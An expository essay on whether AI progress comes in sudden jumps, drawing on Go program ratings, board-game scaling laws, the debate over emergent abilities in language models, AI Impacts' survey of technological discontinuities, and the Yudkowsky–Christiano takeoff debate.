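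| Year | Rating compared with the champion | Chance of winning one game | Chance of winning a five-game match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 below | 9% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 200 below | 24% | 9% |
| 2 | Equal | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 200 above | 76% | 91% |
| 4 | 400 above | 91% | 99.3% |

The program's rating rises at a constant rate, but most of the change in its odds of winning the match comes in the two years when it goes from 200 points below its opponent to 200 above. In a longer match, the odds change even more abruptly. Over 25 games, a program 200 points behind would have only a 0.2% chance of winning.

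The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was about 350 points below Lee Sedol, which would have given it about a 1% chance of beating him in a five-game match. The version that played Lee five months later was 595 points stronger on DeepMind's scale, which raised its chance to about 94%. DeepMind used the result of the match in calculating that rating, so the 94% figure isn't independent evidence. At the rate earlier programs had improved, the same change would have taken three years. The threshold of beating Lee therefore made the change look more dramatic than it was, but AlphaGo had still improved much faster than earlier programs.

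### The best humans are close together

On DeepMind's scale, AlphaGo was rated 3,144 when it beat Fan, the European champion, and the world's best players were rated about 3,600. That gap of about 450 points is only a seventh of the distance from Crazy Stone to AlphaGo Zero. A program gaining 200 points a year would close it in a little over two years. People who follow only matches against famous professionals would see programs lose for decades and then, soon after the first win, beat every professional.

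In DeepMind's tests, extra hardware alone took AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength. Brundage thought this might mean that humans occupy "a fairly small band" of possible skill levels. He saw the same pattern in Atari games. Programs were roughly comparable with people only around 2014 and 2015, and by March 2016 their average score across the games was about six times the human level.

However, the band is narrow only near the top. Programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner to champion in Go, and by one count 49 years in chess. The small differences in skill among the best players can explain why programs went quickly from beating one professional to beating all of them, but they can't explain why Go programs improved so quickly after 2015.

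### Money and methods can arrive all at once

Brundage suggested tracking several AI records instead of one, such as the best result by a small team with a modest computer and the best by a large team with a huge computer. When a company enters a field of hobbyists, the overall record switches from the small-team record to the large-team one. This looks like a jump even if both records have been rising steadily.

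The size of such a jump can be estimated from the historical fit for Go programs. A tenfold increase in compute was associated with 246 more rating points, and programs gained an average of 84 points a year, so a sudden tenfold increase would put a program about three years ahead. A ten-year jump would take around 2,600 times as much compute. These estimates are rough because compute explained only half of the variation in ratings.

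The size of the jump from new hardware also depends on when someone uses it. Brundage thought that if DeepMind had started the same project 10 or 20 years later, faster hardware might have taken the same algorithms from amateur to superhuman play in one leap. The underlying technology would have improved no faster, but nobody would have measured the steps in between.

A new method's early progress can also go unnoticed because it doesn't change the record. In a hypothetical example, the best programs have a rating of 2,000 and gain 50 points a year, while a new kind of program starts at 800 and gains 400 a year. After three years the new programs reach 2,000, but the old ones are at 2,150 and still hold the record. A year later the new programs lead by 2,400 to 2,200. The record has risen by 250 points in a year instead of the usual 50, and from then on it rises by 400 a year. This looks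 abrupt to anyone following only the record, but tracking both methods would have made it possible to predict when the new programs would overtake the old ones to within a few months.

Something like this happened in Go. Researchers had tried neural networks since the 1990s, but the networks couldn't compete with the leading programs. Then they improved rapidly. According to Brundage, Facebook's DarkForest gained two or three dan ranks in a few months before January 2016. DeepMind's chart comparing AlphaGo with its rivals left out the latest neural-network programs, and Brundage judged that including them would have shrunk AlphaGo's lead slightly.

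### Smooth progress in small games

Real jumps could still happen within a single method. A program given more compute might learn a key idea about the game and suddenly play much better. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, looked for such "spikes" in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, each trying to connect two opposite sides.

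Jones used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks, ranging from a single artificial neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Jones saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training, had them play one another, and tested the best against a program that plays small boards perfectly. On each board, the rating of the best network for a given amount of training compute followed the same pattern. It was flat while the networks played at random, then rose by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute, and levelled off at perfect play.

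Jones found no spikes in Hex, either as compute rose or as the board grew. Adding one row and one column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven, and a formula fitted to the smaller boards predicted results on the larger ones well. Jones warned that this smoothness might be specific to Hex, which has very simple rules.

In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained AlphaZero-style players on Connect Four and on Pentago, a game in which players rotate part of the board after each move. They repeated each training run six times. In both games, as in Hex, ratings rose in a straight line against the logarithm of compute until the players approached perfect play.

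Fitted formulas like these are called scaling laws. They look like logarithms when the measure is Elo, but they are power laws in a more basic quantity. The Elo system assumes that each player has a strength, γ, and that player A's expected score against player B is

γA / (γA + γB)

A rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of this strength. If the rating rises by c points for every tenfold increase in compute, C, then

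rating = c × log₁₀C + constant

γ = another constant × C^(c/400)

In Connect Four and Pentago the exponent was 0.55, which corresponds to 220 Elo points per tenfold increase in training compute. A player with twice its opponent's training compute is then 2^0.55 = 1.46 times as strong and should score 59%. In Hex the exponent is about 1.25, and a player with twice the compute should score about 70%. Neumann and Gros didn't know why the exponent was so much higher in Hex. Apart from the games, the studies also differed in that Jones varied the number of layers, while Neumann and Gros kept it fixed.

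Under a power law, every doubling of compute multiplies strength by the same factor, with no jump at the human level or anywhere else before perfect play. But the law doesn't hold in every game. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) found that players of checkers and Oware, another game of capturing pieces, improved steadily with network size up to a point and then abruptly got worse. Both games tend to end in a small set of similar positions with few pieces left. In Oware, the largest networks learned these easy endings well but forgot some of what they had learned about openings, which matter much more. Go and chess don't narrow this way, so this failure may not occur in them.

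A bigger limitation is that scaling laws leave out new algorithms. Jones, Neumann and Gros all used one method throughout, so their formulas describe how much more compute improves that method. AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone came largely from neural networks that Crazy Stone didn't have. Someone in 2013 with a perfect scaling law for the best programs could have predicted how much a supercomputer would improve them, but not how much a network that nobody had built yet would.

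Even for the same method, the numbers may not hold for Go. The 2022 formula for the best network size implies that AlphaGo Zero's network was up to a hundred times too small for the compute DeepMind used to train it. Either DeepMind could have done considerably better with a larger network, or the formula doesn't apply to a different game and type of network. Neumann and Gros didn't determine which explanation is right.

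### "Emergent abilities" in language models

Language models are neural networks trained to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. The average error of these predictions, called the loss, falls smoothly as developers add compute. Scores on particular tasks often didn't improve as smoothly. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, and called an ability emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger ones do.

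One example was an arithmetic test with two- and three-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and Google's LaMDA models did so until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while those trained with 30 to 50 times as many did much better.

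Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. Scores that stay flat as models grow can still rise later, as they did on a test called Word in Context. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one worked example, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training might be to blame. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with the same general design and about eight times the training compute.

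But the size at which an ability appeared varied between models. A version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters did better than chance on 14 tasks that GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and LaMDA, with 137 billion, had failed. Better training data may have been one reason. A forecaster would therefore have needed to know more than the next model's size to predict what it could do.

### How harsh scoring creates a leap

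In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these leaps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Many tests give no credit for a partly correct answer. If a task has T steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the result, then

accuracy = p^T

For a task with 50 steps, a model that has a 90% chance of getting each step right succeeds 0.5% of the time, and a model that has a 99% chance succeeds 60.5% of the time.

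| Chance of getting each step right | Average steps right out of 50 | Chance of completing 5 steps | Chance of completing 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 40 | 33% | 0.001% |
| 0.90 | 45 | 59% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 47.5 | 77% | 7.7% |
| 0.99 | 49.5 | 95% | 60.5% |
| 0.999 | 49.95 | 99.5% | 95.1% |

A small test makes the leap look even sharper. On 100 questions, a model that succeeds 0.5% of the time will score zero more often than not, and so appear to have no ability. The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, which isn't true of real models, but the results for GPT-3 had roughly the shape it predicts.

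Schaeffer and his co-authors tested GPT-3 models of four sizes on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Ability seemed to appear suddenly in the larger models when every digit had to be right, but performance improved smoothly with size when they counted the wrong tokens in the same answers. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance at getting every digit right.

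They also looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that others had identified there appeared under just two scoring methods, one requiring an exact match and the other giving credit only if the model's top choice was correct. LaMDA's sudden gains on multiple-choice questions disappeared when they scored the models' probabilities with the Brier score instead.

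This explains the arithmetic results well, and it means that someone tracking the share of correct digits could have seen the improvement coming. The leap still matters to users, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses whether such an ability should still count as emergent, which depends largely on how the word is defined.

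But strict scoring doesn't guarantee a fast rise. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) combined the same formula with a typical scaling law for language models and found that halving the error takes about 90 times as much training compute. At that rate, going from p = 0.90 to p = 0.99 would take about 3 million times as much. If a model's score rises sharply over a much smaller range of compute, strict scoring can't be the whole explanation. Its developers may also have improved the training, or the skill being tested may improve faster than prediction in general.

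### Leaps that survive gentler scoring

Wei and colleagues had already considered strict scoring and called it an incomplete explanation, because sudden gains also appeared on classification tasks, which have no chain of steps to get wrong. They added that strict marking of final answers couldn't explain why the intermediate steps had become better than chance.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models on the same data and tested them on 12 sets of questions. On eight sets, scores improved steadily as the models' loss (their error in predicting text) fell. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematical word problems, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. Models of different sizes with the same loss got about the same scores, so the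 threshold depended on the loss and not directly on model size.

Du and colleagues still found a threshold on the exam questions when they measured the probability that a model gave to the right answer, instead of marking each answer right or wrong. The Brier score improved somewhat before the threshold, but a model with no knowledge of the answers can improve its Brier score just by assigning less extreme probabilities. Once the loss fell below about 2.2, scores climbed gradually, so the result is better evidence for a change in the rate of improvement than for a sudden jump in performance.

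Some tasks may be impossible for models below a certain size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has enough layers, and presents this as a strong argument against the mirage theory. The result proves that real thresholds are possible, but the task was purpose-built, so we can't tell how many of the leaps on ordinary benchmarks have the same cause.

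The clearest sharp change appears when researchers track models during training. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied small models of five sizes, with ten training runs per size that differed only in their random starting numbers. One task was to recognize a repeating sequence and continue it. A model's probability for the right token stayed very low for thousands of steps, then shot up between one saved version and the next. Probability is a smooth measure, so strict scoring can't have produced this jump.

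The jump came at a different time in each run, and some runs of the smaller models never had one. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, and every run at the two largest sizes succeeded. The cause seems to lie in the models' attention heads, the parts that determine which earlier tokens a model uses. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump into the version saved just before it, the earlier version gained most of the ability.

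These models were tiny by current standards, and most of the tests used a single prompt. A benchmark combines many skills, so its total score can rise smoothly even if each skill improves in jumps. In the later paper, Neumann and Gros describe a theory that language models learn separate skills one at a time, starting with the most common. In this theory, the models learn each skill suddenly, but because there are many skills and they get steadily rarer, the overall loss falls along a smooth power law. Their own game-playing programs fit the theory only partly. The programs learned common positions better than rare ones, but their error rose gradually as positions became rarer, with no sharp line between learned and unlearned.

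The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) concludes that the choice of measure explains some emergent abilities but not all, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures and inside the models.

### Predicting scores that small models can't reach

It is easier to show afterwards that a curve was smooth than to predict where it will go. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing attempts to predict task scores from the loss of smaller models. The scores closely followed a simple linear law in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that well-chosen measures can reduce this irregularity but can't remove it.

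A model's score on a multiple-choice test also depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong answers. A model could raise the probability of the right answer from 20% to 30% and still go from getting the question right to getting it wrong, if the probability of one wrong option rises from 10% to 35%. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured this effect on 12 benchmarks in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). On one science test, the model's raw log-probability for the right answer tracked compute closely on about 90% of questions. That share fell to about 40% when they compared the right answer with the other options, and marking answers simply right or wrong weakened the link further.

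The Brier score had made LaMDA's leaps disappear in the 2023 paper, but it didn't restore the link. So a measure can make progress look gradual and still be hard to forecast.

Forecasting methods have improved since. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that a power law in training compute fits the logarithm of benchmark accuracy well, provided training data stays in proportion to model size. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network to predict later scores from earlier ones on 66 tasks, with an average error of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped curve. But according to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), earlier methods had not been tried on hard reasoning tests such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming. Small models often score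 zero on such tests, so there is no trend to extend.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way around this by making the questions easier. They showed models the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden, and varied how much they revealed. More help had much the same effect as a larger model. In one family of models, scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, stayed at the floor until training compute reached 10²² operations. With half the words of the solution visible, even models trained with about a thousandth of that scored above 7%.

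They then fitted one S-shaped formula to all of these results, with terms for compute and for the amount of help:

accuracy = S(a × log compute + b × help + constant)

S is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, and the full version adds a floor and a ceiling. Setting the help to zero gives a forecast for the original test. In one variant, a stronger model supplied the help, and results from models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations predicted the score of a model trained with a thousand times as many to within 3 percentage points. The larger model scored 25.9%, and a standard scaling law fitted to the same small models gave a prediction 13 points too low. Across several families of models and two much harder tests, the hinting method had a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the standard law.

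This weakens the original claim that nobody can foresee an emergent ability from smaller models. But van Adrichem and colleagues tested their method on models that already existed, and chose the shape of the formula after seeing how the larger models behaved. The method also needs a test with worked solutions, or a stronger model to give the help, and it can't predict an ability that nobody has thought to test.

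### Bounded and unbounded measures

Accuracy and win rates can't go above 100%, while measures such as playing strength have no fixed ceiling. Fogelson and colleagues point out that the two kinds of measure are often different ways of expressing the same performance. On a bounded measure, steady progress tends to appear as little change for a long time, then a rapid rise, then a plateau. Against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo Master's rating implies an expected score of 99.96%, and AlphaGo Zero's implies 99.99%. The two programs are 327 Elo points apart, which is more than a year and a half of progress at the old rate, but the difference would be practically invisible in games against people.

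Tasks with many steps have an unbounded counterpart too. Instead of fixing the length of the task and measuring accuracy, we can fix the accuracy and ask how long a task the model can manage. If it makes a mistake at each step with probability e, the length at which it succeeds half the time is

length = log 0.5 / log(1 − e) ≈ 0.69 / e

With a 10% chance of error at each step, the model can complete a task of about 7 steps half the time. With 1% it can manage 69 steps, and with 0.1% about 690, so each tenfold cut in the error makes the length about ten times as great. On a test made up entirely of 50-step tasks, nearly all of the visible progress would come from the first cut and the early part of the second. The time horizon is based on task length instead. It is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes half the time.

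Which measure is better depends on what people want from the system. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the work every few hours and wants it to be right each time. Once the system almost never fails on tasks of that length, further progress is worth little to this engineer, who would remember a few years in which AI suddenly became useful. The other wants to hand over the longest task possible, and so will keep benefiting and might see steady growth throughout.

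## How common are such jumps in technology, and is AI likely to have more?

Some technologies have jumped far ahead of their trends, though steady progress can also look sudden. AI Impacts looked for such jumps to find out whether AI is likely to produce one, and found ten events that clearly put some measure of progress more than a century ahead of its trend. People still disagree about whether AI is more prone to jumps than other technologies, and AlphaGo is one of their main examples.

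### Ten jumps of a century or more

The researchers started with inventions that seemed likely to have caused jumps, such as the printing press and the cotton gin. They thought of some themselves, searched online for others and offered a bounty for suggestions. For each invention they chose something to measure, such as the pounds of cotton one person could clean in a day, preferring measures they could find data for. This gave them 38 trends in about 21 areas, including computer chess and image recognition but not Go.

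Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more, and 15 had one of a hundred years or more. If we count only robust discontinuities, which clearly broke an established trend, 12 trends had one of a hundred years or more. Ten events caused the discontinuities in these 12 trends, because some events broke more than one trend.

| Event | Date | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
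|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | About 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| Steamship Great Eastern | 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
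| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Power of explosives by weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of weapons across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| High-temperature superconductor | 1987 | Temperature of superconduction | 140 |

On average, 14% of the progress in a trend came from these clear, century-sized jumps. In trends that had at least one, the share was 38%. So even among trends that were likely candidates for such jumps, most progress came in smaller steps.

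An ordinary technology probably jumps less often than these figures suggest, because the researchers picked trends they expected to contain jumps. AI Impacts therefore treats its results as a loose upper bound. The bound is loose partly because some trends covered only short periods, so the researchers may have missed jumps at other times.

On average, a trend had one clear jump equal to a century of progress per thousand years. At that rate, someone who followed 100 unrelated measures for ten years should expect to see about one such jump. A single large jump somewhere in AI would therefore be weak evidence that AI is unusually prone to them, especially if people chose the example after the jump happened.

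Measuring jumps in years also makes fast-moving technologies look smoother than slow ones. If a quantity doubles every year, a result must be about 1,000 times the trend value to be ten years early. Before 1945, the power of explosives took about 500 years to double, so an explosive only 1.4% more powerful than expected would have been ten years early.

### Why these technologies jumped

Before nuclear weapons, explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful, which is two doublings. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, which is 11 more doublings, or over 5,000 years of progress at the old rate. AI Impacts estimates the jump at about 7,000 years.

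The jump in explosive power from nuclear weapons had several causes. Physicists had only recently discovered nuclear fission, which releases far more energy than any chemical reaction. A chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, so engineers couldn't start with a weak bomb and gradually improve it. By the time anyone understood that such a bomb was possible, it was worth an enormous effort, and the United States spent the equivalent of $23 billion in 2018 dollars. The bombs weren't clearly a cheaper way to produce an explosion, though the evidence on cost is poor.

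The record speed for crossing the Atlantic jumped in 1919 without any new physics. Passenger liners had been getting slightly faster for about 80 years. Aeroplanes improved much more quickly after 1903, but this didn't affect the record until one could fly some 1,600 miles without landing. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in a converted bomber. It took about 16 hours, at roughly four times the liners' record speed.

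The Wright brothers' first aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, a speed that ocean liners reached in 1909. If it had had enough range to cross the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only six years ahead of the ships. The jump grew to 351 years while aeroplanes were getting faster but still couldn't fly far enough to compete.

Intercontinental missiles also had to reach a minimum range. The Soviet R-7, first tested successfully in August 1957, cut the minimum time to deliver a weapon from Moscow to New York from around 14 hours to 24 minutes. Rising rocket speeds made this jump foreseeable, but it depended on rockets improving faster than aeroplanes.

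People could have made a similar forecast for the 1919 flight by plotting how far aeroplanes could fly. Nobody could have forecast nuclear weapons this way before the discovery of fission, because the record of earlier explosives contained no evidence of it.

Jumps also often came with a change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change of this kind, and in 14 of those at least one coincided with a discontinuity. Grace warns that this was a quick observation and needs checking. Go fits the pattern, since progress was much faster in the two years after AlphaGo's first jump than before it.

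Many of the jumps had less practical value than their size suggests. The Great Eastern apparently never filled its cargo holds. The Paris Gun could shell a city from 75 miles away, but its shells carried little explosive and it couldn't reliably hit anything smaller than a city. The 1858 telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. It stopped working after about a month.

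Of the 88 discontinuities of ten years or more, 73 came from the 16 trends that measured a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size. The six trends that came closer to measuring how well a product did its job had two between them, both of less than a century. Playing strength belongs with those six, since the point of Go is to win, so a ten-year jump in Go would be more unusual than one in the height of buildings.

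AI Impacts also looked at AlexNet, a convolutional network that helped to start the boom in deep learning. In 2012 it made far fewer mistakes than earlier programs in ImageNet, a contest in labelling photographs. It was less than ten years ahead of trend, whether the researchers used the error rate, its logarithm or its inverse, but they had only two years of earlier contest results to compare it with. AlexNet and chess were the only AI trends in the collection, and neither had a discontinuity of ten years.

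### Does AlphaGo tell us anything about AI in general?

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, used AlphaGo Zero as evidence in a long argument with the economist Robin Hanson over how suddenly AI could become powerful. As Yudkowsky understood him, Hanson expected AI to depend on accumulated knowledge and on specialised parts from many companies, so that no single laboratory could get far ahead. AlphaGo Zero came from one laboratory, was simpler than its predecessors and used none of the knowledge about Go that people had built up over centuries, yet it was stronger than anything before it.

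Yudkowsky acknowledged that AlphaGo wasn't a general AI, and that Go lets a program practise against itself without contact with the outside world. But he argued that even narrow programs shouldn't improve as AlphaGo did if AI progress were naturally slow and dependent on a whole economy of suppliers. He also admitted that he hadn't predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against it.

Hanson replied that success at one narrow task is little evidence that a single system could outgrow the rest of the world at nearly everything. Computer scientists have long had simple tools that outperform people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. AlphaGo Zero was another such tool, but most practical problems still required complicated combinations of tools, and he saw no reason to think that one more would change that. He thought progress averaged over all tasks had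 been slow enough that human-level AI might take centuries.

Hanson was right that Go is a poor guide to most work, because its rules are fixed, the winner is always clear, and a program can play millions of practice games. But his estimate of centuries now looks far too long. Large language models also weaken his comparison of AI to a collection of separate tools, because they use one type of network to write, translate, program and do mathematics. However, these models came from a large industry with many suppliers and competitors, which is closer to what Hanson expected than to a single laboratory overtaking the world.

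In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson named some evidence that could change his mind, including examples of big, lumpy innovations that made a large difference to a system's performance and evidence of important differences in architecture between the brains of humans and other primates.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviewed arguments for expecting jumps on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at most tasks. It found no convincing reason to expect them at more than the "extremely low base rate for all technologies". The phrase "extremely low" predates the finished count of 38 trends, after which Grace concluded that discontinuities were more common than she had thought, though still not that common.

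The review was also sceptical of AlphaZero as evidence, because even if it was a jump in playing several games with one program, it wasn't clear that anyone had been trying hard to do that before. AI Impacts would expect more jumps if recent AI progress included a jump of at least ten years on a measure that people had already worked to improve. Strength at Go comes close to meeting this condition, since programmers had worked on it for decades and AlphaGo Zero was roughly ten years ahead of trend.

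### Do jumps become rarer as a field grows?

In his 2021 conversations with Yudkowsky, Christiano argued that jumps happen mainly in fields where few people have worked, which would explain AlphaGo without making it typical of AI. A large laboratory entering a field of individual programmers can quickly make improvements that nobody has had the time or money to try. As more people join, they use up the easy improvements, and each new idea contributes a smaller share of the total. Progress then looks more like that of an industry, such as computer chips or solar panels, than like a single innovation.

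Go supports the claim about neglected fields, since Christiano described Zen, one of the strongest programs before AlphaGo, as mostly the work of one programmer. But AI Impacts' collection doesn't test the claim, because nobody compared the number of jumps in a trend with the effort behind it. Grace lists this as an open question.

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for Christiano, and he called them the outer limit of what seemed plausible for AI. He pointed out that the United States accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending, and that the bomb project took only a couple of percent of the US portion. This makes the jump look less like a surprise from a small team, but it also shows that a jump can happen in a small part of a very well-funded field.

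Yudkowsky's main objection was that after a jump, we can always define the field narrowly enough to say it was neglected. Few people were trying to build a strong Go program in 2015, but companies were spending billions on better software. Similarly, few people were building aeroplanes in 1903, but many were working on other ways to travel. The claim that jumps happen in neglected fields only helps a forecaster who defines the field beforehand. If the next important advance comes from an unpopular approach to AI, the money spent on popular ones won't make it gradual.

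Christiano argued that new approaches usually start out worse than the old ones. People notice them, invest in them and improve them before they take the lead, which gives forecasters time to see them coming. Aeroplanes had 16 years of visible progress before they beat ships across the Atlantic. Forecasters had much less warning in Go, where only ten months separated the December 2014 paper on move-predicting networks from AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui.

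The two also disagreed about whether small changes in technology lead to small changes in results. Yudkowsky pointed out that AlphaGo contained little that was new compared with everything AI researchers already knew, yet it broke the trend in playing strength, which was the measure that mattered. He gave a nuclear reactor as another example. Each generation of neutrons in a chain reaction produces the next, and the reaction grows or dies depending on whether the multiplication factor, k, is above or below 1:

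neutrons after n generations = starting number × kⁿ

A small difference in k can determine whether a reactor sustains a reaction. Over 10,000 generations, the number of neutrons grows about 22,000-fold if k = 1.001 but shrinks to about a 22,000th of its starting value if k = 0.999.

Yudkowsky's favourite example of a sudden jump was human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees have similar brains, but only humans have built spacecraft. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build spacecraft, while AI developers are deliberately trying to make their systems useful, so he expected them to find and sell the intermediate versions. Yudkowsky thought this missed the point, because human brains still prove that a modest change in design can produce a huge change in ability.

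The reactor and the human brain show that gradual changes in inputs can produce abrupt results, but not how often this happens in AI. Yudkowsky said he couldn't have picked out Go in 2015 as the trend that would break, and would have had to bet on many trends at once. Such a bet would be a fair test of his view, but in these exchanges he and Christiano never agreed on which trends to include or how many breaks to expect.

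### The industry argument since 2021

AI has since become one of the largest areas of investment in the world, as Christiano expected. In 2021 he guessed that the world spent around $10 billion a year on AI research and development, and thought this might rise into the trillions. Yudkowsky didn't rule out enormous spending, but said that if a single AGI project passed $50 billion, an observer should start to lean slightly towards Christiano's view. The growth of investment counts in Christiano's favour, but it doesn't show that jumps have become rarer, which is the more important part of his argument.

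Christiano's forecast for AI programming tools was much too low. Just after OpenAI released Codex, a model that writes code, he suggested that its value might quickly reach under $10 million a year and then double annually. Five doublings would bring that to at most $320 million by 2026, but AI programming tools now earn billions. He was badly wrong about the pace of growth, but revenue can double several times a year without any single jump. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or took a massive leap in two, so almost any outcome would have been compatible with his view.

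Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed more clearly about what it would take to improve on GPT-3, which Christiano thought didn't really understand what was going on. Yudkowsky expected that fixing this would require a big architectural innovation. Christiano thought that larger models, perhaps trained towards a different goal, would be enough. Leading language models still use transformers, as GPT-3 did, which favours Christiano's view. This evidence is not conclusive, because developers have also changed how they train the models, and the two men often disagreed about which changes should count as big.

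The relation between model size and performance is a better measurement, because it partly separates new ideas from new spending. Christiano said any big break in this relation would be significant evidence for Yudkowsky's view. He thought any important task might have one innovation worth as much as making the model ten times larger, but that such innovations would account for a minority of progress. He estimated that transformers were only about a factor of three ahead of an improved version of the older networks they replaced.

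Model size is a less useful measure now that developers also improve models by training them further after they have learned to predict text, and by giving them more time to work on each answer. The total compute needed to reach a fixed score is a more complete measure. Christiano noted that for image recognition, this compute had been halving in a little over a year. If he is right, most of the decline in the compute needed for such tasks should come from many modest improvements. If Yudkowsky is right, a few ideas should each cut it by a large factor, including on tasks that many well-funded teams were already working on.

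Under the industry argument, strong competition should also keep the best laboratory's lead small, while a secret or neglected idea could put one laboratory far ahead. In Go, other programs were beating professionals without a handicap about a year and a half after AlphaGo first did so. Several companies now have general-purpose models of similar strength, which suggests that important ideas spread quickly or rivals find them independently. Unreleased models make the true lead hard to measure.

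The recent acceleration in AI doesn't settle the argument, because both men expected progress to speed up. Christiano imagined AI output doubling every year until AI took over the research, then doubling in six months and then in three. Yudkowsky predicted that programs would take less and less time to go from first succeeding at a task to overtaking the best humans. Christiano also expected the world economy to double within four years before it first doubled within one, but neither doubling has happened yet.

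To tell a series of jumps from a change of pace, we would need to compare each new model with the trend just before it. The ten-year threshold that AI Impacts used for bridges and ships is too high for this. On a measure that doubles every six months, a model one year ahead of the trend would already score four times the expected value, and a model ten years ahead would score about a million times that value.

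## Has progress in general-purpose AI jumped since 2024?

On most measures that researchers track, general-purpose AI has improved about twice as fast since 2024 or 2025 as it did before, but its jumps in level have been small compared with AlphaGo's. Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026, was about five months ahead of the company's earlier trend, while AlphaGo was years ahead of the trend in Go.

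### How to score a model that does many things

Go programs can share one rating scale because they all play the same game. Language models do thousands of different jobs, and no single benchmark stays useful for long, because old models score near zero on hard benchmarks and new models score near 100% on easy ones. A capability index combines many benchmarks by simultaneously estimating each model's ability and each question's difficulty.

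The research group Epoch AI publishes a general index of this kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a smaller one that covers mathematics:

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. In a hypothetical example with a = 1, an easy question has a difficulty of 0 and a hard one has a difficulty of 3. A model with an ability of 0 gets the easy question right half the time and the hard one 5% of the time. If another model gets the hard question right half the time, its ability must be 3, so even without asking it the easy question, we can work out that it would answer correctly 95% of the time.

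This is the Elo formula in another form, with questions in place of opponents, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI chose the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150.

A time horizon measures AI ability in human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and estimated the task length at which each model succeeded half the time.

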